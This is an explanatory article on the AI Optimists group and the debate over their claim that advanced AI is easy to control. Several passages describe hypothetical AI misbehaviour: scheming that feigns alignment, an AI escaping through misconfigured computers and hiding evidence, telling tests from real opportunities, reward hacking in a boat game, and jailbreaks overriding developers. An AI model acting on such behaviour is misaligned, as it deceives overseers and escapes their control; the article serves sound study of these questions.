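# The AI Optimists and Their Views on Open-Source AI after Artificial General Intelligence

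## Who the AI optimists are

The AI optimists are a small group around two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who took the name in late 2023. Belrose and Pope argue that people will find advanced AI easy to control, and they put the risk that it drives humanity extinct at about 1%. Belrose also supports open-source AI, and Pope worries about the concentration of AI resources in a few hands. Together, these views raise the awkward question of whether anyone should be free to download and run an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The group has no known joint statement on that question. Individual members have given their opinions in essays, interviews and forum comments, many of them from 2023 and 2024. Other writers have since used "AI optimist" for quite different positions.

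### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Writers define the threshold differently, so their forecasts about AGI may concern systems of different ability.

Alignment means getting an AI to have the aims its developers or users intend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an early failure of alignment in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2016, he and his colleagues at OpenAI were training an AI to steer a boat in a racing game. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but the AI found that it could score by endlessly driving through a barrel in the middle of the course, bouncing off the walls, catching fire and going round to hit the barrel again. Belrose and Pope call an AI controllable if people can reliably shape its behaviour by training it, prompting it and changing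 its internals, a definition that leaves open who those people are.

An AI model consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, or retrain it for a new purpose, but the weights alone are not enough to check what went into it. For a model to be open-source in the strict sense, the developer must also release the code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study the model and rebuild it. Many writers use "open source" for both.

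Belrose's employer, the research organisation EleutherAI, is at the more open end of open-source AI. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed her in January 2024 for NonZero Newsletter's *Inside the Mind of AI*, which included segments on "Eleuther's extra open open-source AIs" and on why she supports open-source AI.

### Belrose, Pope and the events of 2023

Belrose leads EleutherAI's research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. *Nora Belrose*, her author page at the research group FAR.AI, summarizes two of her earlier papers. One introduced the "tuned lens", a method that translates the activity in each layer of a language model into a guess at the next word, so that researchers can see how the prediction develops. The other described an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in which the attacking programs won by tricking KataGo into serious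 blunders rather than by playing better Go. This is an odd item in an optimist's record, since it shows that a much weaker player can exploit a very capable system. One could also read it as evidence that a system can be superhuman at its task and still easy to manipulate.

Pope studied physics and applied mathematics at the University of Rochester, finished in 2019 and began a doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University that autumn. In *The conscience of AI*, a profile the university published in February 2024, he said he had at first feared that the default path of AI "would end up quite poorly for us". With his supervisor, Xiaoli Fern, he studied how small a change to a film review would flip a language model's classification of it from positive to negative. The work led to a conference paper in 2021 and lessened his fear. By the time of the profile, he put the chance of "pure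 AI doom" below 1%. A study of film reviews is weak support for a view about AGI, but Pope's published case rests on other arguments.

He said AI "is ultimately a lot easier to control than people are", and his remaining fears were about people. He thought the public paid too little attention to the over-centralization of AI resources. He could imagine governments or companies using AI for more effective censorship, and he warned of a "values lock-in", in which social progress stops.

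In September 2023 Pope won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest on AI worldviews run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. His entry, "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn", argued against a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new domains while its behaviour departs from human values. People who expect such a turn often point to human evolution, which took our ancestors from apes to spacefarers in a very short time by geological standards. Pope replied that this happened for specific, mechanistic reasons, and that it is evidence about AI only if those reasons also apply to AI.

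The optimists had support from within the AI safety world. Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI, gave the prize to one founder for disputing one of the main grounds for that worry. It also recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability work, which the other founder, Belrose, leads.

Both founders joined a public debate on the Effective Altruism Forum the same month. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a possible cause of human extinction. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development had recently drawn attention to the idea of slowing AI down. Ben West, who worked at the Center for Effective Altruism, observed in *Debate series* (West, 2023) that many uncertainties remained, and he signed up eleven people to debate them, two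 of them anonymous and all writing as individuals. They ranged from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Belrose and Pope. Three posts were to open the debate on September 16: David Manheim on what a pause would involve, Thomas Larsen with a policy proposal, and Belrose on the risks of pausing.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the debate afterwards in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) that October. He reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but that they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether governments could achieve one and whether it would help. There was some agreement that a successful pause would involve a ban on frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Alexander's example was any model trained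 with more computing power than GPT-4. His description of the participants fits Belrose and Pope only loosely, because someone who gives extinction a 1% chance thinks AI might destroy the world but considers it very unlikely.

Belrose called her contribution "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". *Nora Belrose*, an index page to Alexander's blog, contains his summary of her position. He says she argued that alignment research is going well and that a pause might spoil it. Unused computing power would accumulate during the pause, and progress afterward could then be too fast for researchers to study. The pausing countries might also lose their lead to China. Belrose also predicted that illegal laboratories would appear in the pausing countries, use hardware abroad remotely, and care less about safety than the legal ones had.

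Two months later, in November 2023, Belrose and Pope launched a website called AI Optimism, together with their essay "AI is easy to control". There they gave the 1% figure and called extinction by AI "a tail risk worth considering". At least one researcher who thought the danger was far greater welcomed the essay as substantive but disputed its conclusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2024* (2024), Alexander recommended reading the pair and said they were the first people he would approach for a debate with both sides, though he was still unsure how much he agreed with them.

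It is harder to establish who else belonged to the group. Belrose wrote that "the others in the Optimist community" were preparing posts with her and Pope, and Pope told Oregon State that he "and some others" were putting together resources for the public conversation. Neither named the others on those occasions, and no reliable list of members has turned up. Co-authorship doesn't establish membership either. ML Anthology's *Belrose, Nora*, a catalogue of her research papers, includes a 2024 study she wrote with Pope, Lucia Quirke and Alex Mallen on the order in which neural networks learn patterns from their data, but the study doesn't show what Quirke or Mallen thinks about existential risk from AI.

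### The quarrel over the word "optimism"

Karl von Wendt, who feared advanced AI but called himself basically an optimist, took the group's name to describe a way of thinking. In an online discussion, he wrote to Belrose that optimism is the tendency to give good outcomes more weight than their expected value warrants, and bad outcomes less weight. His example was a start-up founder, who has to believe that the company will succeed and so counts favourable evidence more heavily. He said he would have expected more caveats from Belrose and Pope if they thought their own view was balanced.

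Belrose answered that neither she nor Pope used the word that way. They meant "an object-level belief that alignment is easy", along with "a couple ethical/political values". Another participant defended her, saying that people on the forum called themselves pessimists all the time and nobody asked them to prove their neutrality first. A fair look at the evidence can also lead to a strong conclusion. Belrose added that she thought AI safety experts were a self-selected and unusually pessimistic group, and that she was at least as well placed as they were to judge the issue.

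The selection argument has some force, because people who think alignment is easy have little reason to make a career of worrying about it. But it also applies to the optimists, since two people who start a website called AI Optimism are not a random sample of machine-learning researchers. Belrose is surely entitled to define what their label means, but von Wendt's suspicion was about how she and Pope arrived at their belief, and only the arguments for that belief can dispel it.

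The half of Belrose's definition about values matters more for the question of open-source AI, but she did not say in that exchange which ethical and political values she meant. The label by itself therefore does not commit anyone to open models, even if both founders dislike concentrated power. A person could accept every technical claim in "AI is easy to control" and still want access to the most capable systems tightly restricted.

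When Belrose mentioned "the Optimist community" in another discussion, one critic thanked her and Pope for their detailed arguments but asked them not to found a tribe. The critic wrote that most people who have thought about advanced AI, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, do not see themselves as members of an optimist or a pessimist community, and that talking about such communities tends to create them and to cause new divisions between friends.

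Someone replied bluntly, "I think you're playing dumb." This person argued that the effective altruist and rationalist communities (the latter are the writers and readers around the forum LessWrong) were already pessimistic, and that the optimists' name was a reaction to that. The person also disliked the name and agreed that identities built on optimism or pessimism would be terrible, but objected only to treating an accurate description as false just because it might harden into an identity.

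The critic responded with numerical estimates. In 2019 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, put the total risk at 10–20% in 2022, and Alexander guessed about 33% in 2023. In 2021 John Wentworth thought his own research plan had a better than even chance of working in time. These people had not given up, but the risks implied by their estimates are at least ten times what Belrose and Pope allow, though the estimates cover somewhat different events. A community that considers 10% hopeful will look gloomy to someone whose estimate is 1%. The critic was right that the field held a wide range of views, but Belrose and Pope were still well outside most of that range, as the reply had argued.

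Another participant in the same discussion explained why the name irritates people. "Optimism" can mean either a belief that doom is unlikely or a cheerful disposition, and most people regard cheerfulness as a virtue. If one side of a factual dispute names itself after a virtue, the other side seems to have a character flaw, regardless of the evidence.

### Accelerationists, techno-optimists and other optimists

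Several other movements and essays with similar names were circulating in 2023, which made confusion even more likely. The best known is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. It is first known to have appeared in a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. Forbes later identified one of them as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Followers of e/acc want technology, especially AGI, to advance without restriction. Verdon and his co-founders base their case on thermodynamics. They argue that the universe tends towards greater entropy, that life speeds this up by using energy, and that a civilisation fulfils the universe's purpose by spreading and using ever more energy. Most followers consider the extinction risk from AGI negligible. They add that even if it were not, free markets would deal with it better than a central regulator,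 and competition among many AGIs would be the best route to alignment.

Some e/acc views are close to those of Belrose and Pope, who also think the risk is small and were also sceptical of central control. In a January 2024 post, Alexander called the optimists "like e/acc, except they've thought about it a lot". He also cited a poll in which e/acc had a net favourability of minus 51% with the American public, behind Scientology and Satanism, so the optimists had practical reasons to keep their distance as well. The larger difference is in their premises. Belrose and Pope argue from the way developers train neural networks that people can stay in charge of the result. Verdon's writing, by contrast, has a strain of "post-humanism", and the Bloomberg journalist Ellen Huet was especially unsettled by the idea that natural selection might lead AI to replace humans as the dominant species. Someone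 who finds that prospect acceptable can support AI development without believing that alignment is easy.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-creator of one of the first web browsers, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on October 16, 2023, a few weeks before the AI Optimism website appeared. The manifesto is about technology as a whole. He argues that growth depends on technology, that free markets are the best way to produce it, and that AI combined with abundant energy could bring the cost of meeting human needs close to zero. Several newspapers read the manifesto as a statement of effective accelerationism (e/acc), and Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his social media profile. The statistician Nate Silver said that he agreed with 84% of the manifesto's statements but objected to accelerationism when it comes to extinction risk from AI.

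That same November, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out his own version of techno-optimism. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, wrote that it combines ideas people often think conflict, and that no single slogan such as "stop" or "go faster" captures it.

Clark's use of "optimist" is the one most likely to mislead a reader today. In his 2025 speech he sorted people by what they expect the technology to be able to do. Technology pessimists think AGI is impossible, while technology optimists think it can be built, will be powerful and may be close. By that standard nearly everyone who fears AI is an optimist, and Clark called himself one while also saying "I am also deeply afraid". He also expressed optimism about alignment, though he said success was not certain. Yet he thought it would be "extraordinarily arrogant" to expect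 working with such a technology to be easy or simple, which directly contradicts "AI is easy to control", though he did not name it. He was afraid because, in his experience, AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and because they had begun to contribute code to the tools that would build their successors.

Alexander knew the Belrose and Pope group well enough to recommend it, but he has also used the term in Clark's sense, to mean people who expect rapid progress in capability. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), he worried that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus might claim victory over "the AI optimists" on a technicality. Elsewhere the phrase has hardly any technical meaning. AI Salon, a club for people who want to try out generative AI together, calls itself "a community of AI optimists".

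Journalists have also called the computer scientist Yann LeCun an AI optimist. He publicly urged colleagues to speak up if they disbelieved the extinction scenarios, or believed that people can make AI safe, and thought open-source platforms were the best way to do it. Yoshua Bengio, whom the same coverage portrayed as the pessimist, disputed each point. LeCun agrees with Belrose on open source, but no reliable source connects him with her group.

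### The founders since 2024

Belrose maintained her public position in the year after the launch. Wright's interview with her in January 2024 opened with her low score on an "AI doomer test". In a podcast episode on November 17, 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Nora Belrose* (2024), she again disputed the scenario in which an AI pursues dangerous goals of its own once it becomes powerful enough. She also discussed her technical work, including a method for erasing a chosen concept from a neural network and the finding that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, which she thought might matter for safety.

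There is less on record about her after that. An undated EleutherAI staff page lists her as head of interpretability and includes the safety of open-weight models among her team's topics. ML Anthology lists two papers she wrote with Gonçalo Paulo for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Both concern sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into features that a person can recognise. According to the title of one paper, sparse autoencoders "Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features". That is a reason for caution about inferring a model's aims from its internal activity, but it doesn't show that she has changed her mind about whether people can control AI.

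Belrose's second conversation with Wright may date from this later period. The listing in NonZero Newsletter dates the recording to February 2024, but the topics, which include the step-by-step "chain-of-thought" reasoning behind a recent acceleration in AI, fit early 2025 better. Belrose said that AI might take her job within two years, and they then discussed whether to open-source AI and "two roads to AI authoritarianism". If the later date is right, she was by then expecting very capable AI soon and thinking about its political dangers. The list of topics doesn't show whether she still thought control would be easy, and no dated statement from 2025 or 2026 has turned up in which she reaffirms or withdraws that belief.

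Pope's estimate of less than 1% dates from February 2024, before most of the systems that people now argue about existed, so quoting it as a current forecast would be a mistake. There is also no reliable account of what happened to the AI Optimism website or whether anyone still works under its name.

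## The belief that advanced AI will be easy to control

Belrose and Pope made their technical case in "AI is easy to control", the essay that launched their website. The essay compares controlling AI with raising children. Parents and schools can't see into a child's brain or adjust it directly, but they set examples and use rewards and punishments, and most children grow up reasonably decent. AI developers can do the same with an AI, and they can also read and change every number inside it. Belrose and Pope concluded that AI, even superhuman AI, would stay "much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future". Because they estimated the chance of extinction at 1%, they considered AI "not the dominant source of risk in the world".

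They also argued that a future AI might be uncontrollable in a strict sense, because it thinks faster than people can supervise it, but that developers could still easily instil human values in it. An AI with those values would need less supervision. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critique of the essay, reproduces the passage.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, did not believe that anyone could think carefully and fairly about the subject and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover as low as 1%. One of his reasons was that some people won't control their AIs even if doing so is easy, so he expected a takeover anyway. An AI could also seize power without killing everyone, so his estimate and Pope and Belrose's would cover slightly different events. But Byrnes called a takeover likely, and the difference between that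 and 1% is much too large to be explained by definitions.

### Gradient descent and hidden plans

Developers set a network's weights by a procedure called gradient descent. They give the network an example, compare its output with the output they wanted, and express the error as a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and then repeats the process with more examples:

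new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss)

A network with a single weight of 2 multiplies its input by 2, so an input of 3 produces 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is also 9. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −18, so a step size of 0.01 raises the weight to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the error falls to about 6.05. Training a large language model involves the same calculation for billions of weights at once.

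Belrose and Pope call an AI a "white box" because developers can observe and modify everything inside it, whereas a brain is a "black box" to the people who try to shape it. They wrote that if anyone had the same access to a brain, an algorithm could work out exactly which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour.

They used the same point against the fear that an AI might conceal its plans. In a passage that Byrnes quoted, they wrote that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely" to do so in future. "Notice" is a figure of speech. Training can dismantle the circuitry that the plot takes up in the network and rebuild it into something that improves performance, without anyone having to discover the plot or know which weights it uses.

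Gradient descent tends to remove a plan that makes the AI less accurate or occupies circuits that could be put to better use. But its updates depend only on the loss. If an AI behaves well in training as part of a plan, the plan helps keep the loss low, and nothing in the procedure targets it for removal. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's post, agreed that gradient descent makes it harder for an AI to preserve thinking that is useless in training. He did not think anyone understood the tendencies of neural networks well enough to rule out an AI that cooperates during training and pursues other goals afterwards, though this was not his main worry.

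Developers must also decide what the loss should measure. According to *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, parents never have to write down everything they value, because a child already wants much the same kinds of things they do. Developers, however, need a target, and nobody knows how to specify one that would remain safe if a superintelligent system pursued it with all its ability. Even with a good target, training might produce an AI that pursues something else that was only correlated with the target in the training examples.

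Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the white-box argument on different grounds. In Soares (2023), *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, which he wrote after only skimming the essay, he said that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding" what they do. He wrote that interpretability research is slow, and that people would probably learn from it how to make AI more capable before they learned how to align it. Developers would then move to the more capable designs, and interpretability researchers would have to start catching up again.

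Pope replied, with some irritation, that Soares had misunderstood the white-box point. Pope said it was that an optimizer with access to a system's weights controls the system better than one without, even if the person running the optimizer has no idea how the system works. This had almost nothing to do with interpretability, he said. Pope was right about what the essay meant, since the calculation in the one-weight example needs the slope of the error but no theory of the network. But his reply still leaves developers dependent on what they can measure. They can train a system they don't understand to do better on a test, but they may not know what else the training has changed.

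Byrnes was tired of the terms "black box" and "white box" and proposed that everyone stop using them. He wrote that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", whereas aircraft designers could quickly explain why a plane tends to pitch left. But researchers can inspect and train all of a language model's weights, which they cannot do even with a mouse's brain. He thought neither fact was enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

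Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought "decades" was too gloomy and expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than ten years. One commenter suggested tracing a model's answers to its training data instead of its circuits, and recalled a paper supposedly showing that power-seeking answers came from science fiction and AI safety discussions. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought this was probably Anthropic's work on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects an output. He corrected the claim, noting that Anthropic had found such texts among the influential examples but had not shown that they were the main cause.

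### Experiments and escape

Belrose and Pope wrote that developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment", meaning everything it sees, and can repeat an experiment exactly. Unlike psychologists studying people, researchers can put an AI in many simulated situations, change something inside it, and compare its behaviour with and without the change. They can also wipe its memory each time so that it never adapts to them.

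Pope had already made much of this comparison in the pause debate of September 2023. He sorted methods of control into prompting, training and direct changes to cognition, and argued that each works better on AIs than on people. A person who threatens or deceives an AI faces no consequences, and can try many versions without the AI remembering any of them. Employers aren't allowed to put electrodes in their employees' brains to make them more devoted to the job, but AI researchers routinely do the equivalent to AIs. A $50 million process for controlling one person would be a poor investment, while the same process for an AI would pay for itself because the developer can copy the result. For these reasons, Pope expected research on controlling AIs to advance much faster than research on controlling people.

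He also argued that each of OpenAI's assistants up to GPT-4 had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and he saw no strong reason for this trend to reverse. A commenter answered that the trend would reverse once an AI became able to reverse it. AIs run on human-built computers, which hackers often take over through ordinary misconfigurations. An AI as capable as those hackers could do the same, then alter its own weights and hide the evidence.

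Pope replied that people don't live in a prison at all, so even a leaky one is an extra restriction on an AI and can't make it less controllable than a person. He conceded that an escaped AI's ability to copy itself across the internet counts against controllability, but he thought his other points outweighed it. His reply is a good argument that AIs are easier to control than people, but a weaker argument that they will be controllable enough, since society can survive many disobedient people and might not survive the escape of one very capable AI.

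Soares had little faith in controlled tests because he thought a capable AI would find ways to tell a simulation from a real chance to act in the world. He suggested that readers imagine how they would do this in the AI's place. If he is right, repeating a test a million times may show only how the AI behaves in tests. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. Soares added that first scientific theories tend to fail outside the conditions in which people developed them, as even Newtonian mechanics did at high energies. Physicists could learn from that failure and try again, but he doubted that anyone could after a superintelligent AI had used its first real opportunity against humanity.

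Pope's reply to Soares did not address the point about simulations. Belrose came closest to an answer when she told Byrnes that developers can stop an AI's reasoning at any time, make it explain itself in human language, and return it to an earlier state. Those powers are useful against an AI that can recognize a test if the explanation is honest and someone finds the problem before it is too late to go back.

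### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Many people took them as evidence that developers could not control even the chatbots of 2023. Belrose and Pope disagreed because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". In the pause debate, Pope compared developers and users to table-tennis players. The ball keeps changing direction because the players keep hitting it, which does not mean that it is uncontrollable. Similarly, he argued, a model usually does what the last person to work on it wanted.

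Marks did not see how this helped. The developer had wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever the input, and a hostile user could get it to do so with little effort, so the developer had failed at alignment even though the attacker had succeeded. A commenter called Noosphere89 defended the essay by arguing that a human is still in control because a human has to carry out the jailbreak.

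That defence is correct, but it also shows how little is guaranteed by calling an AI "controllable". Jailbreaks are poor evidence that AIs will pursue aims of their own, but they do suggest that users may be able to override a developer's wishes. This will not reassure readers who worry about misuse, since the users in control may be malicious.

### Evolution and learned values

The analogy with evolution is among the most common arguments that training will fail. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people use birth control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated this as the main example of an optimization process failing to align a mind. Pope disputed the analogy in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and again in his prize-winning essay.

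Soares used the analogy to argue against the claim that present methods work. He imagined someone who had trained squirrels to reproduce and was pleased with the results. Squirrels don't invent birth control, but we can't infer from that what cleverer squirrels would do. He argued that good behaviour by today's AIs is likewise no evidence of how AIs with many more options would behave.

Pope answered that drawing conclusions about machine learning from evolution is "only slightly less absurd" than drawing conclusions about cheesy humour from dairy products. Evolution and machine learning are both called optimization, but their results have different causes. In the pause debate, he had described evolution as an optimizer that makes many slightly different copies of a model, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. Gradient descent calculates a useful change to every weight, so it does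 far more with each step. Pope used this difference to argue against the related worry that natural selection among AIs would favour those that copy themselves and grab resources. He expected developers' choices about training data to matter much more.

Marks agreed that evolution is a misleading guide to many aspects of alignment. But Pope's rebuttal, if it succeeds, only removes a reason for pessimism. Soares used squirrels to make a point that doesn't depend on biology, that a system may behave well only because it has not yet had the ability or opportunity to behave badly. The optimists need a positive reason to think good behaviour will last.

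The AI Optimists expect advanced AI to be easy to control partly because it learns from human data. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text that people wrote, much of which expresses what people value. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Belrose and Pope argued that human values are easy to learn from such material.

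Soares thought the AI Optimists had confused understanding what people want with caring about it. An advanced AI will of course be able to work out what people want, he wrote, but it won't care by default. Pope said their claim was instead about the order in which a network learns things and which features it can most easily use in making decisions. He argued that human values are among the easy ones, so developers building increasingly capable systems will get an aligned AI before they get one that could destroy civilization by itself.

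The belief that advanced AI will be easy to control is an empirical prediction, and much of the optimists' case depends on it. Pope offered some support for it in his reply to Yudkowsky, who had used the example of an AI whose only aim is to duplicate a strawberry. Pope thought developers should start with a system that has broader aims and then modify it, because the available data contains far more examples of people with many aims than of single-minded fanatics.

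Soares replied to this kind of reasoning with an example. An AI that learned to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann might use his habits of thought to notice that it was not human, that strange creatures were trying to use it, and that it had better find out what it really wanted before helping them. Human thought patterns could therefore lead the AI to an unfriendly conclusion. The example assumes that the AI has motives separate from the thought patterns it learned, which is very close to what Belrose and Pope deny.

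Belrose and Pope had also stressed that people's inborn drives are fairly simple. Byrnes, who studies those drives, was puzzled by this. He guessed that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what the lines are, so knowing that the code is short does not help much. He also pointed out that RLHF captures adults' preferences, which differ from inborn drives. An adult's sense of humour, for example, has little in common with the hormones and brain signals that make a baby laugh. Sotala suggested a more charitable reading: if the drives are simple, researchers who can experiment freely on AI minds should not need too long to reproduce them.

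Marks had a different doubt about the comparison with people. He guessed that people care about each other partly because they grow up among others of similar ability with whom they have to cooperate. Advanced AIs will deal mostly with other AIs, so if the analogy holds at all, they may learn to care about each other.

### The counting argument for scheming

Belrose and Pope addressed the fear of scheming in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024). A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power.

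The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had given a central argument for expecting AIs to scheme. He argued that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because pretending to be helpful serves nearly all of them. There are many more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something favours non-schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

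Belrose and Pope responded with an argument that has the same structure but a false conclusion. Networks that only memorize their training examples can answer new questions in any way, so they vastly outnumber networks that learn a real pattern, which must answer correctly. By this reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that only memorizes.

They worked this out for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10 to the power of 430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The training set in the experiment they cited had 992 problems. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 assignments get all of those problems right, and nearly all of these assignments are useless on new problems. Yet the real networks learned to solve problems they had not seen.

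Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for failing on held-out data and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance elsewhere. In one example, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though it passed close to many parameter settings that scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%. Something in gradient descent therefore strongly favours networks that do well on new data.

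According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments make the mistake of relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability if there is no reason to favour any. The rule works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But someone who applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest would wrongly expect dice to balance often on their corners, and someone who applied it to "either it happens or it doesn't" would give every event a 50% chance.

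They also argued against the idea that an AI has a separate component that holds its goal, and that training might put any goal there. Their view, which they call goal reductionism, is that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. Their example is a hospital system that generates several plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. One might say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it searched through an enormous number of plans, they argued, it would find plans that fool the scorer rather than start blackmailing the management. In one such plan, the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

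The hospital case is a good example of how searching hard for a high score need not produce a system that schemes cleverly. But it also shows a system going badly wrong because its score differed from what its owners wanted, which is the failure Marks feared most.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't by itself justify a number that low, so they also relied on what networks tend to learn. They noted that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it can escape. But they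 covered these points very briefly and left the details to a future post.

The main objection is that the parody counts functions, meaning complete lists of answers, when it should count settings of the weights, which are what training chooses among. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so someone who counts settings would correctly predict that networks learn simple patterns and generalize. Critics who count this way can accept all the evidence about addition and still ask whether friendly goals are simple.

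One participant in a later discussion of the essay contrasted the single possibility "the goal is helpfulness" with the many alternatives, such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". The participant argued that a specification that leaves the goal blank and fills it at random is shorter than one that names helpfulness, so simplicity and counting support the same conclusion. Another participant, who had rated the essay very highly, lowered the rating after reading a comment by Byrnes but still wondered what the corrected argument was. This person asked what the counting added if simple goals are more probable.

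The same participant cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Countless strange rules would have fitted the altered games equally well, but the AI learned the intended one. Similarly, some language-model assistants follow instructions in other languages even though their instruction training was in English.

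These results count against the idea that training produces goals at random. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because the game-playing AI did not know it was in training and could not have pretended. The participant with the list of goals accepted that counting provides "negligible evidence for AI doom" if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, but thought one should assume that a powerful AGI can already deceive. Deception also takes more computation than honesty, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but the same participant thought this might be a very small point in the optimists' favour. Pope had made a version of this argument in the pause debate, saying that networks favour the shortest circuits that solve a problem.

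### AI that goes on learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from neural networks that finish learning before they are deployed. Byrnes's main technical objection was that the most powerful future AI may not work this way. He asked Belrose and Pope to state clearly that they would disavow their essay if developers trained that AI in a meaningfully different way from a language model. He added that they could still argue that the new kind of AI was easy to control, but they would need a new essay.

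The alternative he had in mind was "brain-like AGI", which would learn by trial and error from rewards and keep changing its own weights as it thought and acted. Spending ten minutes on a hard scientific question slightly changes a person's brain, and the changes from the first five minutes help with the next five. The language models of 2023 did not change their weights while answering.

Byrnes found several of the essay's arguments weaker when he applied them to such a system. Controlling what it sees gives less control over what it thinks, since a person can stare into space and work out something new about string theory. Hidden aims might last longer, because people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspected that the brain-like learning method edits desires much more crudely than gradient descent does. Experiments also go out of date, because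 even reading the morning newspaper makes the AI slightly different from the one researchers tested.

Speaking only for herself and not for Pope, Belrose replied, "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM" (large language model). She thought they held whenever developers use white-box optimization to align an AI, which would include Byrnes's brain-like system. Even if developers could only write prompts, she argued, being able to run controlled experiments would leave them better off than people who try to influence other people. She was not puzzled that people have secret desires, because she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to remove them all. In response to the newspaper example, she said researchers could let the AI keep learning in different test environments and watch what happened. She conceded that learning on the job is less stable,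 but said the instability harms an AI's abilities as well as its alignment, so a critic would have to show that it harms alignment more and that nobody would notice the harm in training.

Sotala also thought Byrnes had gone too far, arguing that someone who had spent a year reading Sotala's thoughts and resetting his memory would still understand him after he had read a newspaper. Byrnes granted that the newspaper would probably be harmless, but said the better comparison was with how a person's values change over years. He expected businesses to want general-purpose AIs that can learn whatever a job requires, just as a start-up founder has to keep learning about dozens of things. He thought no standard test could cover all the situations such an AI might end up in.

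Belrose's reply is strong as a general claim about tools, because developers of a brain-like AGI could still read its weights, copy it and train it. It is a weaker defence of the original evidence, since facts about how language models generalize do not automatically carry over to a system that learns differently. Her proposal to test the AI while it learns helps only while the tests resemble the work the AI will do. Byrnes feared that someone would decide language models were safe, combine one with open-ended learning in the real world to make it more powerful, and never check whether the reasons for thinking it safe still applied.

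### Systems that people cannot supervise

Marks was unsure whether he and the optimists had the same kind of AI in mind. He too was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people. He was concerned about AIs far beyond that level that behave well in a laboratory and are then deployed in the world, where they interact with each other and people can't easily follow what they do.

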